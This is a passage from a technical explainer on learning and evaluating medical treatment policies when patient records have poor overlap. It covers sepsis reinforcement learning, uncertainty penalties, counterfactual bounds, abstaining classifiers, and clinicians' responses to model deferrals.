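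If a trial is acceptable, even a small one can be useful. With 50 patients in each group and recovery rates near 60 percent, the standard error of the effect is about 10 percentage points. A trial of this size can distinguish an effect of −30 points from one of +20, but not −5 from +5. Investigators could begin with patients just outside the supported region, whose likely effects are easiest to infer from existing records, and go further only if the results are reassuring. If no trial is acceptable and no other hospital has suitable records, the system should continue to abstain.

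## Decisions made in sequence

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. In intensive care, doctors adjust doses every few hours, and each dose affects the patient's condition at the next decision. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state a patient might be in. To learn from records how patients would fare under a new policy, an analyst would ideally use histories in which doctors happened to follow it from start to finish.

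### How overlap shrinks with each decision

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient histories with two possible actions at each decision, and doctors chose each action half the time. A new policy always takes the same one. About 5,000 histories match the policy at the first decision, 2,500 match it at the first two, and only about 10 match it at all first ten. Yet the propensity score is 0.5 at every decision, so every decision would pass a cut-off of 0.1.

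Histories don't have to match exactly if the policy involves some chance. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, weight each history by a product of ratios, one for each decision:

w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the patient's state at decision t, aₜ is the recorded action, π is the probability of that action under the new policy, and π_b is its probability under the doctors' practice. A policy that takes one of the two actions 80 percent of the time has a ratio of 1.6 when the doctor took that action and 0.4 otherwise. The table gives the effective sample size, defined earlier, for 10,000 histories.

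| Decisions | Policy always takes one action | Policy takes it 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 7,400 |
| 5 | 310 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 10 | 460 |
| 18 | 0.04 | 39 |

Most research on treating sepsis with learned policies considers at most 18 decisions per patient. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the standard setup, which runs from 24 hours before sepsis begins to 48 hours after, in four-hour steps. Each action combines one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). With 25 possible actions, a policy and a doctor may agree much less than half the time.

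Shorter steps capture rapid changes in a patient's condition but add more ratios to the product. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on histories of up to 80 hours, which gives up to 80 decisions with one-hour steps and up to 10 with eight-hour steps. They capped the largest weights and evaluated a softened version of each policy, which follows the policy's recommendation 90 percent of the time and imitates doctors otherwise. Without this softening, a single disagreement between the policy and the doctors would give a history a weight of zero. The estimates therefore describe a policy slightly closer to the doctors' practice than the one a hospital would use.

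A policy keeps more overlap if it leaves most decisions to doctors, because the ratio is 1 wherever it follows their practice. If it changes only 2 of 18 decisions, and doctors made the same choice as the policy half the time at each of those 2, about 2,500 of the 10,000 histories match the policy. A policy that abstains from most decisions is therefore much easier to evaluate, provided doctors still practise as they did in the records.

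Another way around the shortage is to assume that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This turns the problem into a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a model can learn from single steps. Ten thousand histories of ten decisions contain 100,000 steps, and about half of those match the policy in the example. But the recorded state may omit something important, such as how long a patient's blood pressure has been low. The records must also cover the states the policy would lead to. If the policy withholds fluids for 12 hours, patients may reach a condition that doctors never allowed to develop.

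### Which actions need support

Comparing two treatments requires records of both, but evaluating a policy requires records only of the actions it might take. Oberst and colleagues therefore define the region with adequate propensity scores for a policy π as

B(ε, π) = {x : Pr(A = a | X = x) > ε for every action a with π(a | x) > 0}

In the earlier example, the hospital could adopt a policy of giving the drug to every patient with normal kidneys and nobody else. Every action under this policy has a propensity of at least 0.5, including withholding the drug from older patients with impaired kidneys, so the hospital can use its records to evaluate the policy for all 1,000 patients. Compared with past practice, 300 more patients with normal kidneys would get the drug, adding 30 recoveries, and 50 younger patients with impaired kidneys would no longer get it, adding 2.5. The records still can't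 show whether a policy that gave the drug to older patients with impaired kidneys would do better.

OverRule, the rule-learning algorithm described earlier, can describe this region if it labels patients by the same condition.

Oberst and colleagues tested this on 64,593 patients treated with one of four antibiotics for urinary tract infections at two academic medical centres between 2007 and 2017. The policy was a conservative reading of an American guideline for uncomplicated infections in women. It prescribes nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole, unless the patient has taken that drug or shown resistance to it in the past 90 days. It also avoids trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole if local resistance is 20 percent or more. If neither drug is suitable, it prescribes ciprofloxacin. It never prescribes the fourth drug, levofloxacin, so a patient could be in the region even if no doctor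 would have prescribed them levofloxacin.

The rules included 64 percent of the patients. To check them, Oberst and colleagues listed criteria for patients to whom the guideline clearly applies, such as non-pregnant women aged 18 to 55 without a catheter. About 14,000 patients met these criteria, and the rules included 96 percent of them. This is good evidence that the rules cover the patients for whom the guideline was written, but weaker evidence about the roughly 28,000 other patients in the region. Oberst and colleagues take those patients as a sign that doctors follow the guideline more widely. They also ran the test with an α of 0.95, below the 0.98 they recommend for finding gaps.

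An infectious disease specialist recognised most of the rules. One described women treated as outpatients, the most common kind of case, and another seemed to describe fairly straightforward young women in hospital. The specialist found some exclusions less intuitive, such as congestive heart failure, because patients with a well-controlled form could still follow the guideline. Each of these cases involved a single prescription. A policy with 18 decisions needs overlap in every state it could reach.

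### Keeping a learned policy inside the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded histories without trying any new actions. Most methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For a treatment policy, the reward might be 100 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise.

Picking the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates. If all 25 sepsis actions are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-looking action will look about 10 points better than it is. Errors are largest for actions with few records, so the policy tends to choose those. This overestimate then becomes part of the target for the previous decision, so the error carries back to earlier decisions. The AI Clinician, an influential sepsis policy from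 2018, ranked all the available actions in this way.

A direct remedy is to restrict which actions a policy can choose. Batch-constrained Q-learning, introduced in 2019, estimates how likely doctors were to take each action in a given state and excludes actions whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. Sun and Tang used it for their sepsis policies. This applies a propensity cut-off at every step, but overlap can still shrink over the sequence.

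In a recent variant, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate doctors' doses, sampled several actions from it and used a separate value model to choose among them. On held-out patients, the resulting policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than that of the doctors' own practice (95 percent interval 0.091 to 0.300).

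The number of candidates limits how far this policy can move from the doctors' practice. An action with a 1 percent chance of being sampled on each draw has about a 5 percent chance of appearing among 5 candidates and about a 39 percent chance of appearing among 50. Pei and colleagues caution that sampling from the imitation model does not guarantee that the records cover every chosen action.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

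Pessimistic methods keep every action available but lower the value of those with little evidence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalised value as

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

where r̂ is the estimated immediate reward and Γ is a penalty that grows with uncertainty. A common choice for Γ is a constant divided by the square root of N(s, a), the number of times the records contain action a in state s.

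Suppose the last decision in a patient's treatment is between two drugs. Among similar patients, 60 of the 100 who took drug A recovered (60 percent), as did three of the four who took drug B (75 percent). The policy scores each drug by its recovery percentage minus a penalty of 50/√N points, where N is the number of patients who took it. A scores 60 − 5 = 55 and B scores 75 − 25 = 50, so the policy chooses A. If 25 patients had taken B with the same recovery rate, B would score 75 − 10 = 65 and the policy would choose it.

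The result depends on the constant as well as the data. In the original example, any constant below 37.5 would favour B. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) tested several values in small simulated worlds. In FrozenLake, where an agent has to cross slippery ice to reach a goal, large penalties made the policy perform worse than random choice because they suppressed the few recorded successes. The paper reports results for the constant that worked best there, but a hospital can't choose a constant by trying policies on patients.

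A penalty also doesn't make a system abstain, so the system still needs a separate support test. If only four patients had taken each drug, both penalties would be 25 points and the policy would recommend B, despite very little evidence about either drug.

Pessimism can make a policy miss a better action because it is unfamiliar. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two options, one that gives a reward half the time and one that never appears in the data. With a large enough penalty, the policy always takes the known option. The paper's alternative has no penalty and briefly tries the unknown option before settling on one. It did slightly worse than the penalized policy when the unknown option was worse, and much better when the unknown option was better. In medicine,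 however, trying an unknown treatment on patients is an experiment and requires the consent and review described earlier.

### How small unsupported steps compound

Some methods learn a model of how states change and use it to simulate whole courses of treatment. The model makes each prediction from its own previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose it overestimates blood pressure by 1 mmHg at every step, and existing errors grow by 10 percent per step. After 18 steps, the prediction is about 46 mmHg too high. If each step also has a 2 percent chance of taking the patient outside the supported region, the chance of leaving it within 18 steps is about 30 percent.

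Checking each step separately can miss that a treatment sequence has left the supported region. For example, each reduction in a vasopressor dose may be common for patients with the predicted blood pressure, while the real patient's pressure has fallen to a level at which doctors would never have reduced the dose. A system that advises on only the next dose can use a new measurement of the patient to check support before each decision, but one that forecasts the whole course can check only predicted states.

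The early methods used penalties. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO, from 2020, which replaces the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where u measures how much the models in an ensemble disagree. MOReL, from the same year, discourages policies from leaving the known region.

Ni and colleagues instead stop a simulated trajectory when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest level in the recorded data. Many of their trajectories ran for hundreds of steps before reaching this limit. After stopping, the method uses a learned estimate of future value in place of the remaining steps. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile of disagreement cut the average score on one set of tasks from 80.1 to 22.5, because the method relied more on these estimates, which were too high.

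Stopping early therefore differs from abstaining. A medical forecast could stop at the same point but leave the rest blank. For example, it could cover a patient's first 12 hours under a policy, with a note that the records don't support a prediction beyond that.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, Chung, Lee and Oh (2026) train a model to predict the state any chosen number of steps ahead directly, rather than step by step. This reduces the accumulation of errors, but they acknowledge that the model can still extrapolate beyond the data's support when data are scarce.

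### How recent methods compare

Most comparisons use simulated robots because a simulator can run each learned policy and measure how well it does. The results depend heavily on the tasks. On 12 walking and running datasets, Ni and colleagues report an average score of 70.3 for MOPO, 80.0 for its successor MOBILE, 80.1 for their own method and 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On 50 navigation and manipulation tasks, Chung and colleagues report success rates of 4 percent for MOPO, 10 percent for MOBILE and 55 percent for their own method. Three methods that don't learn a model of how states change reached 23 to 44 percent. Chung and colleagues suggest that uncertainty penalties hinder learning when rewards are rare.

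The quality and variety of the data also matter. Ni and colleagues grouped 33 datasets to see when their penalty-free method was among the best.

| Data | Datasets | Method without penalty among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Medical records probably resemble the last row most closely, since doctors usually choose reasonable treatments and often choose the same ones. This is a reason to keep some pessimism in medicine. On one dataset in that row, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But penalties made the results worse on a group of maze tasks with narrow coverage and rare rewards, so pessimism doesn't guarantee good performance. Ni and colleagues also tuned their method by running policies in the simulator, as is common in this research, so all such scores are optimistic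 for a setting where nobody can test policies that way.

### What would have happened in one history

After a bad outcome, a doctor may want to know whether different decisions would have saved that patient. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, separate two reasons why records can't fully answer this. Statistical uncertainty arises because the probabilities of moving between states are estimated from limited data. Causal uncertainty would remain even if we knew those probabilities exactly, because different causal models could produce the same probabilities but disagree about what would have happened to this patient.

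Suppose 40 percent of patients die on a low dose and 30 percent on a high dose, and a patient has died on the low dose. The chance that the high dose would have saved this patient could be anywhere from 25 to 100 percent. It is 25 percent if everyone who would die on the high dose would also die on the low dose, because the high dose would then prevent 10 of every 40 low-dose deaths. It is 100 percent if no patient would die on both doses.

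Lally and colleagues narrow this range with two assumptions. One of them implies that a patient who died on the low dose is no more likely than the average patient to have survived on the high dose, which lowers the upper limit to 70 percent. If each death rate could be off by 5 points in either direction, their formulas give a range from 0 to 75 percent.

The method builds an interval MDP, which has a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability, and calculates counterfactual limits for each step of the recorded history. It then works backwards from the last step, choosing the best action under the worst probabilities within the limits. It looks for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would guarantee a chosen expected reward. An action with no records would have limits close to 0 and 1, so missing overlap appears as a very wide range, much like the worst-case bounds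 described earlier.

In a simulated grid where the true value of a policy was 333, the average bounds were as follows.

| Data used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

More data removed most of the statistical uncertainty, but the causal uncertainty left a range 138 points wide.

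Lally and colleagues also compared their policies with ones based on the Gumbel-max model, a popular causal model that gives one answer where many are possible. They scored each policy by its worst result across all the causal models compatible with the true probabilities. In FrozenLake, their policies averaged 34.6, almost the best possible, and the Gumbel-max policies averaged −4.8. In an aircraft navigation task, the scores were −24.6 and −78.3, though they varied widely between histories. The Gumbel-max model often understated how many actions would have had to change. In a sepsis simulation, robust policies that could change more actions led to fewer deaths.

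These simulations had much better overlap than hospital records because the policy that generated the observed histories chose a random action half the time. Lally and colleagues assumed that the possible transitions are known, although they note that the method can work with transitions inferred from data if users assume a minimum probability for each. They leave hidden confounding to future work.

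### Staying close to a known baseline

A system that tries new settings while running can compare each result with what standard practice would have achieved. That baseline outcome is itself a counterfactual. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate it with the conformal methods described earlier and count a new setting x as safe if

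Y(x) − U + ω ≥ 0

where Y(x) is the observed outcome, U is an upper limit on the outcome under standard practice, and ω is the shortfall the user will tolerate. If the new setting scores 50 and U is 53, it passes with a tolerance of 5 but fails with a tolerance of 2. As failures accumulate, the system becomes more cautious and returns to standard practice more often.

The true baseline can exceed U, so some violations go unnoticed. If users accept violations in a share α of trials and U is too low in a share ε, the system has to aim for a stricter rate:

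α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)

With α at 5 percent and ε at 1 percent, the target is about 4 percent. If a constraint depends on four such estimates, the target falls to about 1 percent.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction, where the system chose the temperature and acidity to raise the yield. The simulator could calculate what the standard settings would have produced. Ordinary optimisation broke the constraint far more often than allowed, while the new method stayed within the limit. The new method was also cautious, since few of the violations it flagged were real. When a larger shortfall was allowed, it returned to the standard settings less often and reached a higher best yield.

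The guarantee holds only if the calibration data represent the baseline correctly. Avery and colleagues also warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most medical uses. The rate counts a blood pressure slightly worse than under standard care the same as a dangerous collapse.

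## Testing the restricted system and running it

A system that abstains outside its supported region can still give wrong predictions inside it, and its filter can withhold good predictions or let bad ones through. Ordinary records don't show these errors directly, so a team has to combine several indirect tests.

### Simulated outcomes on real features

Gutman and colleagues recommend running a simulation before modelling the real outcomes. The team keeps the real features and treatments but invents both potential outcomes for each patient. Overlap is then as poor as in the real data, and the team knows every true effect. The invented outcomes should vary about as much as the real ones and imply clinically plausible effects. Gutman and colleagues also suggest trying several types of outcome function, such as linear and tree-based ones, and controlling how far the doctors' choices are from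 the best ones.

In their own simulation, the effect was a weighted sum of the patient's features, with weights

Δ = √λ × β₁ + √(1 − λ) × β₂

Here β₁ contains the coefficients of a propensity model, and β₂ is a random vector of the same length. If higher outcomes are better, doctors at λ = 1 tend to treat the patients who benefit most, while at λ = 0 their choices are unrelated to who benefits. The table gives averages over six runs with the features and treatments of real heart-failure patients, and lower values in it are better.

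| Policy | True value | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −0.52 | – | – |
| Lasso regression | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.49 |
| Majority vote of several models | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.80 |
| Doctors' choices | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The weighted estimate made the majority vote look better than the best possible policy. The doubly robust estimate stayed close to the truth. (The paper's text lists the majority vote among the policies that did not beat the doctors, but its table shows the vote far ahead.)

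This simulation included only patients inside the propensity cut-offs, so it tested the models and the value estimates but not the filter. To test a filter, a team has to simulate outcomes for the patients the filter would reject, and try several effects for them. In the hospital example, if the simulated effect for older patients with impaired kidneys matches the additive model's −5, the filter seems to reject 200 correct predictions. If the effect is −30 or +20, as in the two rival models, each of those predictions is wrong by 25 points. For a fair test, the team should include all three effects and use the worst result, because an average would depend on how many simulations of each kind it ran.

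Simulations are also a weak basis for choosing between models. Panagopoulos compared 19 models on 112 simulated datasets and five real ones. On the simulated datasets, the model with the smallest error in individual effects placed only 13th on average when models were judged by how large the effect was in the fifth of cases each ranked highest. Rankings from simulated data also did not hold on real data. The study did not test filters, but its results suggest that simulations are better used to find filters that fail than to choose among those that pass.

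### Hiding part of the real data

The earlier test for a single model, which hides the treated patients in one group, also works for a whole system. After hiding them, the team refits the propensity model, cut-offs, outcome model and any readable rules, then counts how many patients in that group still get a prediction. If none of 40 such patients gets one, the true share who would could still be as high as 7 percent.

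The hidden group should resemble a gap that occurs in real data. Prescribing rules usually follow thresholds, so the team might hide every treated patient whose creatinine is above a certain level. Hiding treated patients at random would only make the data sparser. To imitate patients like the nine-year-old, the team removes treated and untreated patients together. In both tests, the team should check how many patients in neighbouring groups lose their predictions, since a filter that rejects half of all patients will catch almost any gap.

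The hidden patients have real outcomes, so the team can see which errors the filter prevented. Suppose the system predicts that 75 percent of the hidden patients recovered on the drug, but only 50 percent did. If the filter rejects the group, it prevents an error of 25 percentage points. If the prediction was right, rejecting the group was still reasonable, because the data available to the system could not have shown that the prediction was right.

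### Comparisons with trials

In a randomised trial, treatment is assigned by chance, so the difference in average outcomes estimates the effect without hidden confounding. A team can build its system on ordinary records, apply it to the trial's participants, and compare the predicted average effects with the trial's estimates, separately for the patients the system accepts and those it rejects.

The comparison needs many patients. If the system rejects 200 participants, half of whom received the drug, and about 60 percent recover, the standard error of the estimated effect in that group is about 7 percentage points. The trial could reveal a 25-point error but not a 5-point one. Trials also tend to leave out patients whom doctors consider unsafe to treat, as the Aldactone trial did, so they often have the same gaps as the records.

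A team can also check its estimates, more roughly, against published effects. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used the records of 453,451 people in New Zealand to predict cardiovascular risk after changes such as lowering blood pressure. They compared effects estimated from those records with published ones. People with high blood pressure had a median five-year risk of 4.9 percent, and lowering their blood pressure reduced the estimated risk to between 3.2 and 4.5 percent, depending on the causal method. The largest estimated reduction was therefore about four times the smallest. A team that finds such a disagreement should hesitate to give doctors a single figure, because the disagreement doesn't show which estimate is correct.

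### Plotting error against the answer rate

You can test whether a filter removes the right cases by ranking the test cases from most to least certain and calculating the error when the system answers only the top 10 percent, then the top 20 percent, and so on. Rejecting cases at random leaves the error unchanged on average, so a useful filter should give a lower error than random rejection of the same share of cases, as the uncertainty filters did on the 2020 benchmarks.

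Suppose the true effect for the hospital's 200 older patients with impaired kidneys is −30, and the additive model is right about everyone else. The root mean squared error for all 1,000 patients is 11.2 points. If the system rejects the 200 older patients, the answer rate is 80 percent and the error falls to zero. If it instead rejects the 200 younger patients with impaired kidneys, the answer rate is the same but the error rises to 12.5 points.

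The team should mark its chosen threshold on the curve, because a deployed system uses a threshold rather than a fixed answer rate. It should also draw separate curves for important groups, because a filter can lower the overall error while leaving it unchanged for a small group with poor predictions.

For a few decisions, the results of every option eventually become known. A laboratory can test a patient's bacteria against several antibiotics, including ones the doctor didn't prescribe. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) uses such data to compare how often doctors and an algorithm chose an ineffective antibiotic and how often they used a second-line drug, counting only the patients for whom the algorithm made a decision. The algorithm's advantage on both measures grew as the deferral rate rose above 40 percent.

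During training, when the algorithm deferred to a doctor, it received the reward for the doctor's choice plus a constant, so it learned to act on the cases that doctors handled worst. A curve of only the algorithm's error would not show this, so a team should also plot the doctors' results for the same patients where possible.

### The value of a policy that abstains

A policy's value is the average outcome if everyone follows it. For a policy that sometimes defers, Gutman and colleagues split the value into two parts:

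V(π) = Pr(answer) × E[Y(π(X)) | answer] + Pr(defer) × E[Y | defer]

The first part is counterfactual, because some patients did not receive the recommended treatment. The second uses the recorded outcomes of deferred patients and assumes that doctors will treat such patients as they did before.

Suppose 60 percent of untreated patients in every group of the hospital example recover. The system recommends the drug to all patients with normal kidneys, advises against it for younger patients with impaired kidneys, and defers on the other 200. Among the 800 patients it answers, 67.5 percent would recover, so the policy's value is

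0.8 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 66 percent

Under current practice, 62.75 percent recover. The whole gain of 3.25 points comes from the patients who get an answer.

To estimate the first part, Gutman and colleagues recommend a doubly robust formula applied to held-out patients:

average of ŷᵢ + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome under the recommended treatment. The weight wᵢ is one over the probability of that treatment if the patient received it, and zero otherwise. The formula starts with the model's predictions and corrects them using the model's errors on patients who received the recommended treatment.

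A team can also calculate how wrong the assumption about deferred patients would have to be to cancel the gain. In the hospital example, abstaining would have to lower the recovery rate of the 200 deferred patients by 3.25/0.2 = 16.25 points. When a system abstains more often, its value depends more on how doctors treat the deferred patients. If it answers for only 30 percent of patients and improves their recovery rate by 4 points, a drop of 0.3 × 4/0.7 = 1.7 points among the rest would cancel the gain.

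### The heart-failure study

Gutman and colleagues applied their whole procedure to the earlier example of choosing a diuretic dose for heart-failure patients whose kidneys begin to fail. Diuretics remove the excess fluid that strains the heart, but they can make the kidney injury worse.

The records came from one large university medical centre and covered 6,940 patients between 2004 and 2015. The decision point was the first blood test in which creatinine had risen by more than 0.3 mg/dL since admission, which happened in 2,157 hospital stays. In about half of them, doctors lowered the diuretic dose within 48 hours. In the rest, they kept it the same or raised it. The outcome was the share of the creatinine rise that had disappeared by the last test within a week:

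recovery = (level at decision − later level) / (level at decision − level at admission)

If creatinine rises from 1.0 to 1.6 and then falls to 1.3, recovery is 50 percent. If it keeps rising, recovery is negative.

They used about 200 features and divided the stays into 1,305 for training, 322 for validation and 530 for testing. The system deferred if the propensity score was below 0.21 or above 0.9, which left 461 of the 530 test patients (87 percent) inside the region. A stricter version also deferred when the effect was too uncertain, with a small allowance for hidden confounding. That removed a further 139 patients, but the paper gives the starting total as 481 rather than 461. The stricter version therefore did not defer for either 322 or 342 patients, which is 61 or 65 percent of the test set. The figure of 461 looks more plausible because a similar comparison in the training data covers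 1,139 of 1,305 stays, which is also 87 percent.

The main results are for the version the paper calls "Inclusive", which uses only the propensity cut-offs, so they don't reflect the deferral of those 139 patients. The table gives estimated average recovery for selected policies.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| Boosted trees | 40.9% | 40.9% |
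| Lower every dose | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| Current care | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| BART | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Keep or raise every dose | 13.4% | 13.3% |

Gutman and colleagues resampled the test patients 10,000 times. Ridge regression did better than current care in 9,972 of these samples, and boosted trees did better in 9,850. However, ridge regression did better than lowering every dose in only 8,058 samples, and boosted trees in only 6,339. The study therefore gives little reason to think that personalised doses protect the kidneys better than one rule for everybody.

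Personalised doses may do more for the heart. The two policies lowered the dose for only about half the patients. The study also estimated how many patients would return to hospital with heart failure within 30 days. The estimated rate was lower under the boosted-tree policy than under current care. It was higher than current care when every dose was lowered, and about as high under ridge regression, the best policy for the kidneys. Deaths complicate this comparison, because some patients who die within 30 days may have returned to hospital had they lived.

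No patient's treatment followed a recommendation from the system, so none of these figures is trial evidence. The estimates also depend on ignorability, although Gutman and colleagues consulted clinicians at length to identify possible confounders. They acknowledge that grouping patients whose dose stayed the same with those whose dose rose mixes two different treatments.

Choosing the best results from a list also makes them look better than they are. The paper compares nine learned policies on the same 530 patients, and the estimates for the best ones have a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points across the resamples. If nine equally good policies had independent errors of 9 points, the one with the highest estimate would look about 13 points better than it was. The exaggeration is probably smaller here, because testing the policies on the same patients makes their errors correlated. Gutman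 and colleagues say the real test would be a clinical trial comparing patients whose doctors see the recommendations with patients whose doctors do not.

### Comparing systems that hide their withheld predictions

A hospital that buys a system may not be able to see the predictions it withholds, although the team that built it can. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) propose the counterfactual score for this situation in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. It is the average score a classifier would get if it could not abstain. If S is the score of a prediction, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and R = 1 when the classifier abstains, then the counterfactual score is E[S] and the usual score on answered cases is E[S | R = 0].

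Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard. A classifier answers every easy case and gets 90 percent right. It answers a random fifth of the hard cases and gets half of those right. Its score on answered cases is 83 percent, but its counterfactual score, the score it would get if it answered every case, is 70 percent. An evaluator who knows the abstention rates can recover the counterfactual score by counting each answered hard case five times.

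This works only because the classifier decides at random whether to answer hard cases. If it never answered them, its hidden predictions could be arbitrarily bad without the evaluator knowing. Choe and colleagues therefore require every case to have at least a small chance of an answer, which is the overlap condition with being answered in place of being treated. They also require evaluation data that the classifier did not train on, so that abstaining is unrelated to the score among cases with the same features.

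Their estimator is doubly robust:

(1/n) Σ [μ̂(Xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Sᵢ − μ̂(Xᵢ))]

where μ̂ predicts the score from the features and π̂ is the estimated probability of abstaining. In simulations, two classifiers scored 86 and 81 percent on the cases they answered, but their counterfactual scores were 86 and 74 percent. When flexible models estimated μ̂ and π̂, the 95 percent intervals contained the true difference in counterfactual scores 95 percent of the time. With linear models they never did, because the classifiers abstained near their decision boundaries, a pattern that linear models can't represent.

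In one test on real images, two classifiers made the same underlying predictions but abstained at different fixed thresholds, with no randomness. The interval for the difference between them correctly included zero. Choe and colleagues explain that this was luck, since both classifiers abstained on similar images and would have done about equally well on them.

They suggest that auditors and vendors could agree on a minimum probability of answering. In medicine, doctors should not receive unsupported predictions at random, so it is safer for the vendor to give the evaluator a random sample of withheld predictions after treatment. Even then, the evaluator can score a prediction only if the right answer is known. For the hospital's older patients with impaired kidneys, an evaluator could score the predicted recovery rate without the drug but not the one with it. The counterfactual score can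 therefore compare predictions for the treatment patients received, but it can't show whether a withheld estimate of the treatment effect was right.

### What doctors do when a system abstains

The formula for a policy's value assumes that doctors react to an abstention as if the system did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which can occur together. Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw every AI prediction, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table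 covers the diagnoses for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| Setting | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they all had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to other diagnoses. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

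The study used written cases rather than real patients, and the clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison with no AI. The system also had information about which predictions were wrong, which a real filter lacks. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that deferred patients receive usual care. Earlier work was more encouraging. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) studies how telling people about a deferral affects their accuracy, and Jabbour and colleagues report that deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions in its wildlife-conservation task. But participants in that task saw either the whole AI output or none of it.

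A message that gives the reason for abstaining may be harder to misread than "the model defers to you". A team should test its wording on doctors before launch to see whether it makes them less likely to consider the treatment. A system that predicts several outcomes should also make clear which predictions it has withheld.

Abstaining can also affect how people treat the advice they do receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that better advice helps only if users remain receptive, and that research has focused on when a model should abstain rather than on how users respond. After launch, a team should therefore record how often doctors follow the recommendations and what they do after an abstention.

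### Who gets no answer

Abstentions are rarely spread evenly across patients. In the hospital example, the system gives an answer for every patient under 70 but for only half of those aged 70 or over. If doctors follow its advice, recovery rises by 3.75 points in the younger group and 2.5 in the older one. Relaxing the filter for older patients would make the answer rates more equal, but it would add predictions that no records support. It is better to collect data on those patients where that is safe.

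Gutman and colleagues compared deferred patients with the others in their training data. On average, the deferred patients had lower peak creatinine (1.7 against 1.9 mg/dL) and more variable kidney function. First admissions made up 52 percent of the deferred patients and 58 percent of the rest. These differences are small. The comparison covers mostly laboratory values and vital signs, so it doesn't show whether the system deferred more often for women or for the oldest patients. A team should report deferral rates for such groups.

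A filter can defer every group at the same rate and still be unfair. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions when a model's confidence is less reliable for them, even if its overall calibration looks good. If the model is overconfident about a rare condition, the filter lets through predictions it should have stopped. The team therefore needs each group's deferral rate, the error among its answered cases, and the outcomes of its deferred cases.

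### How the region changes after launch

The supported region depends on how doctors treated patients in the past, and the system can change how they treat patients in the future. Suppose it recommends the drug to younger patients with normal kidneys, half of whom used to receive it. If doctors follow the advice for 90 percent of them and decide as before for the rest, the propensity score rises from 0.50 to 0.95. A model refitted only to the new records would exclude these patients at a cut-off of 0.9, and the system would abstain on the cases it had handled best.

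The few patients who don't get the drug would also be unusual. A doctor might overrule the system because a patient looks frail, which introduces hidden confounding if the records don't mention frailty. Gutman and colleagues warn that a recommendation system may change the whole course of treatment, not just the decision it was built for.

The team should therefore record each recommendation, whether the doctor followed it and, if not, why. Keeping the older records preserves the comparison as long as outcomes under each treatment haven't changed since. The proton-therapy example relies on the same assumption. If both treatments remain acceptable, randomising some patients in a trial would provide new evidence without relying on that assumption.

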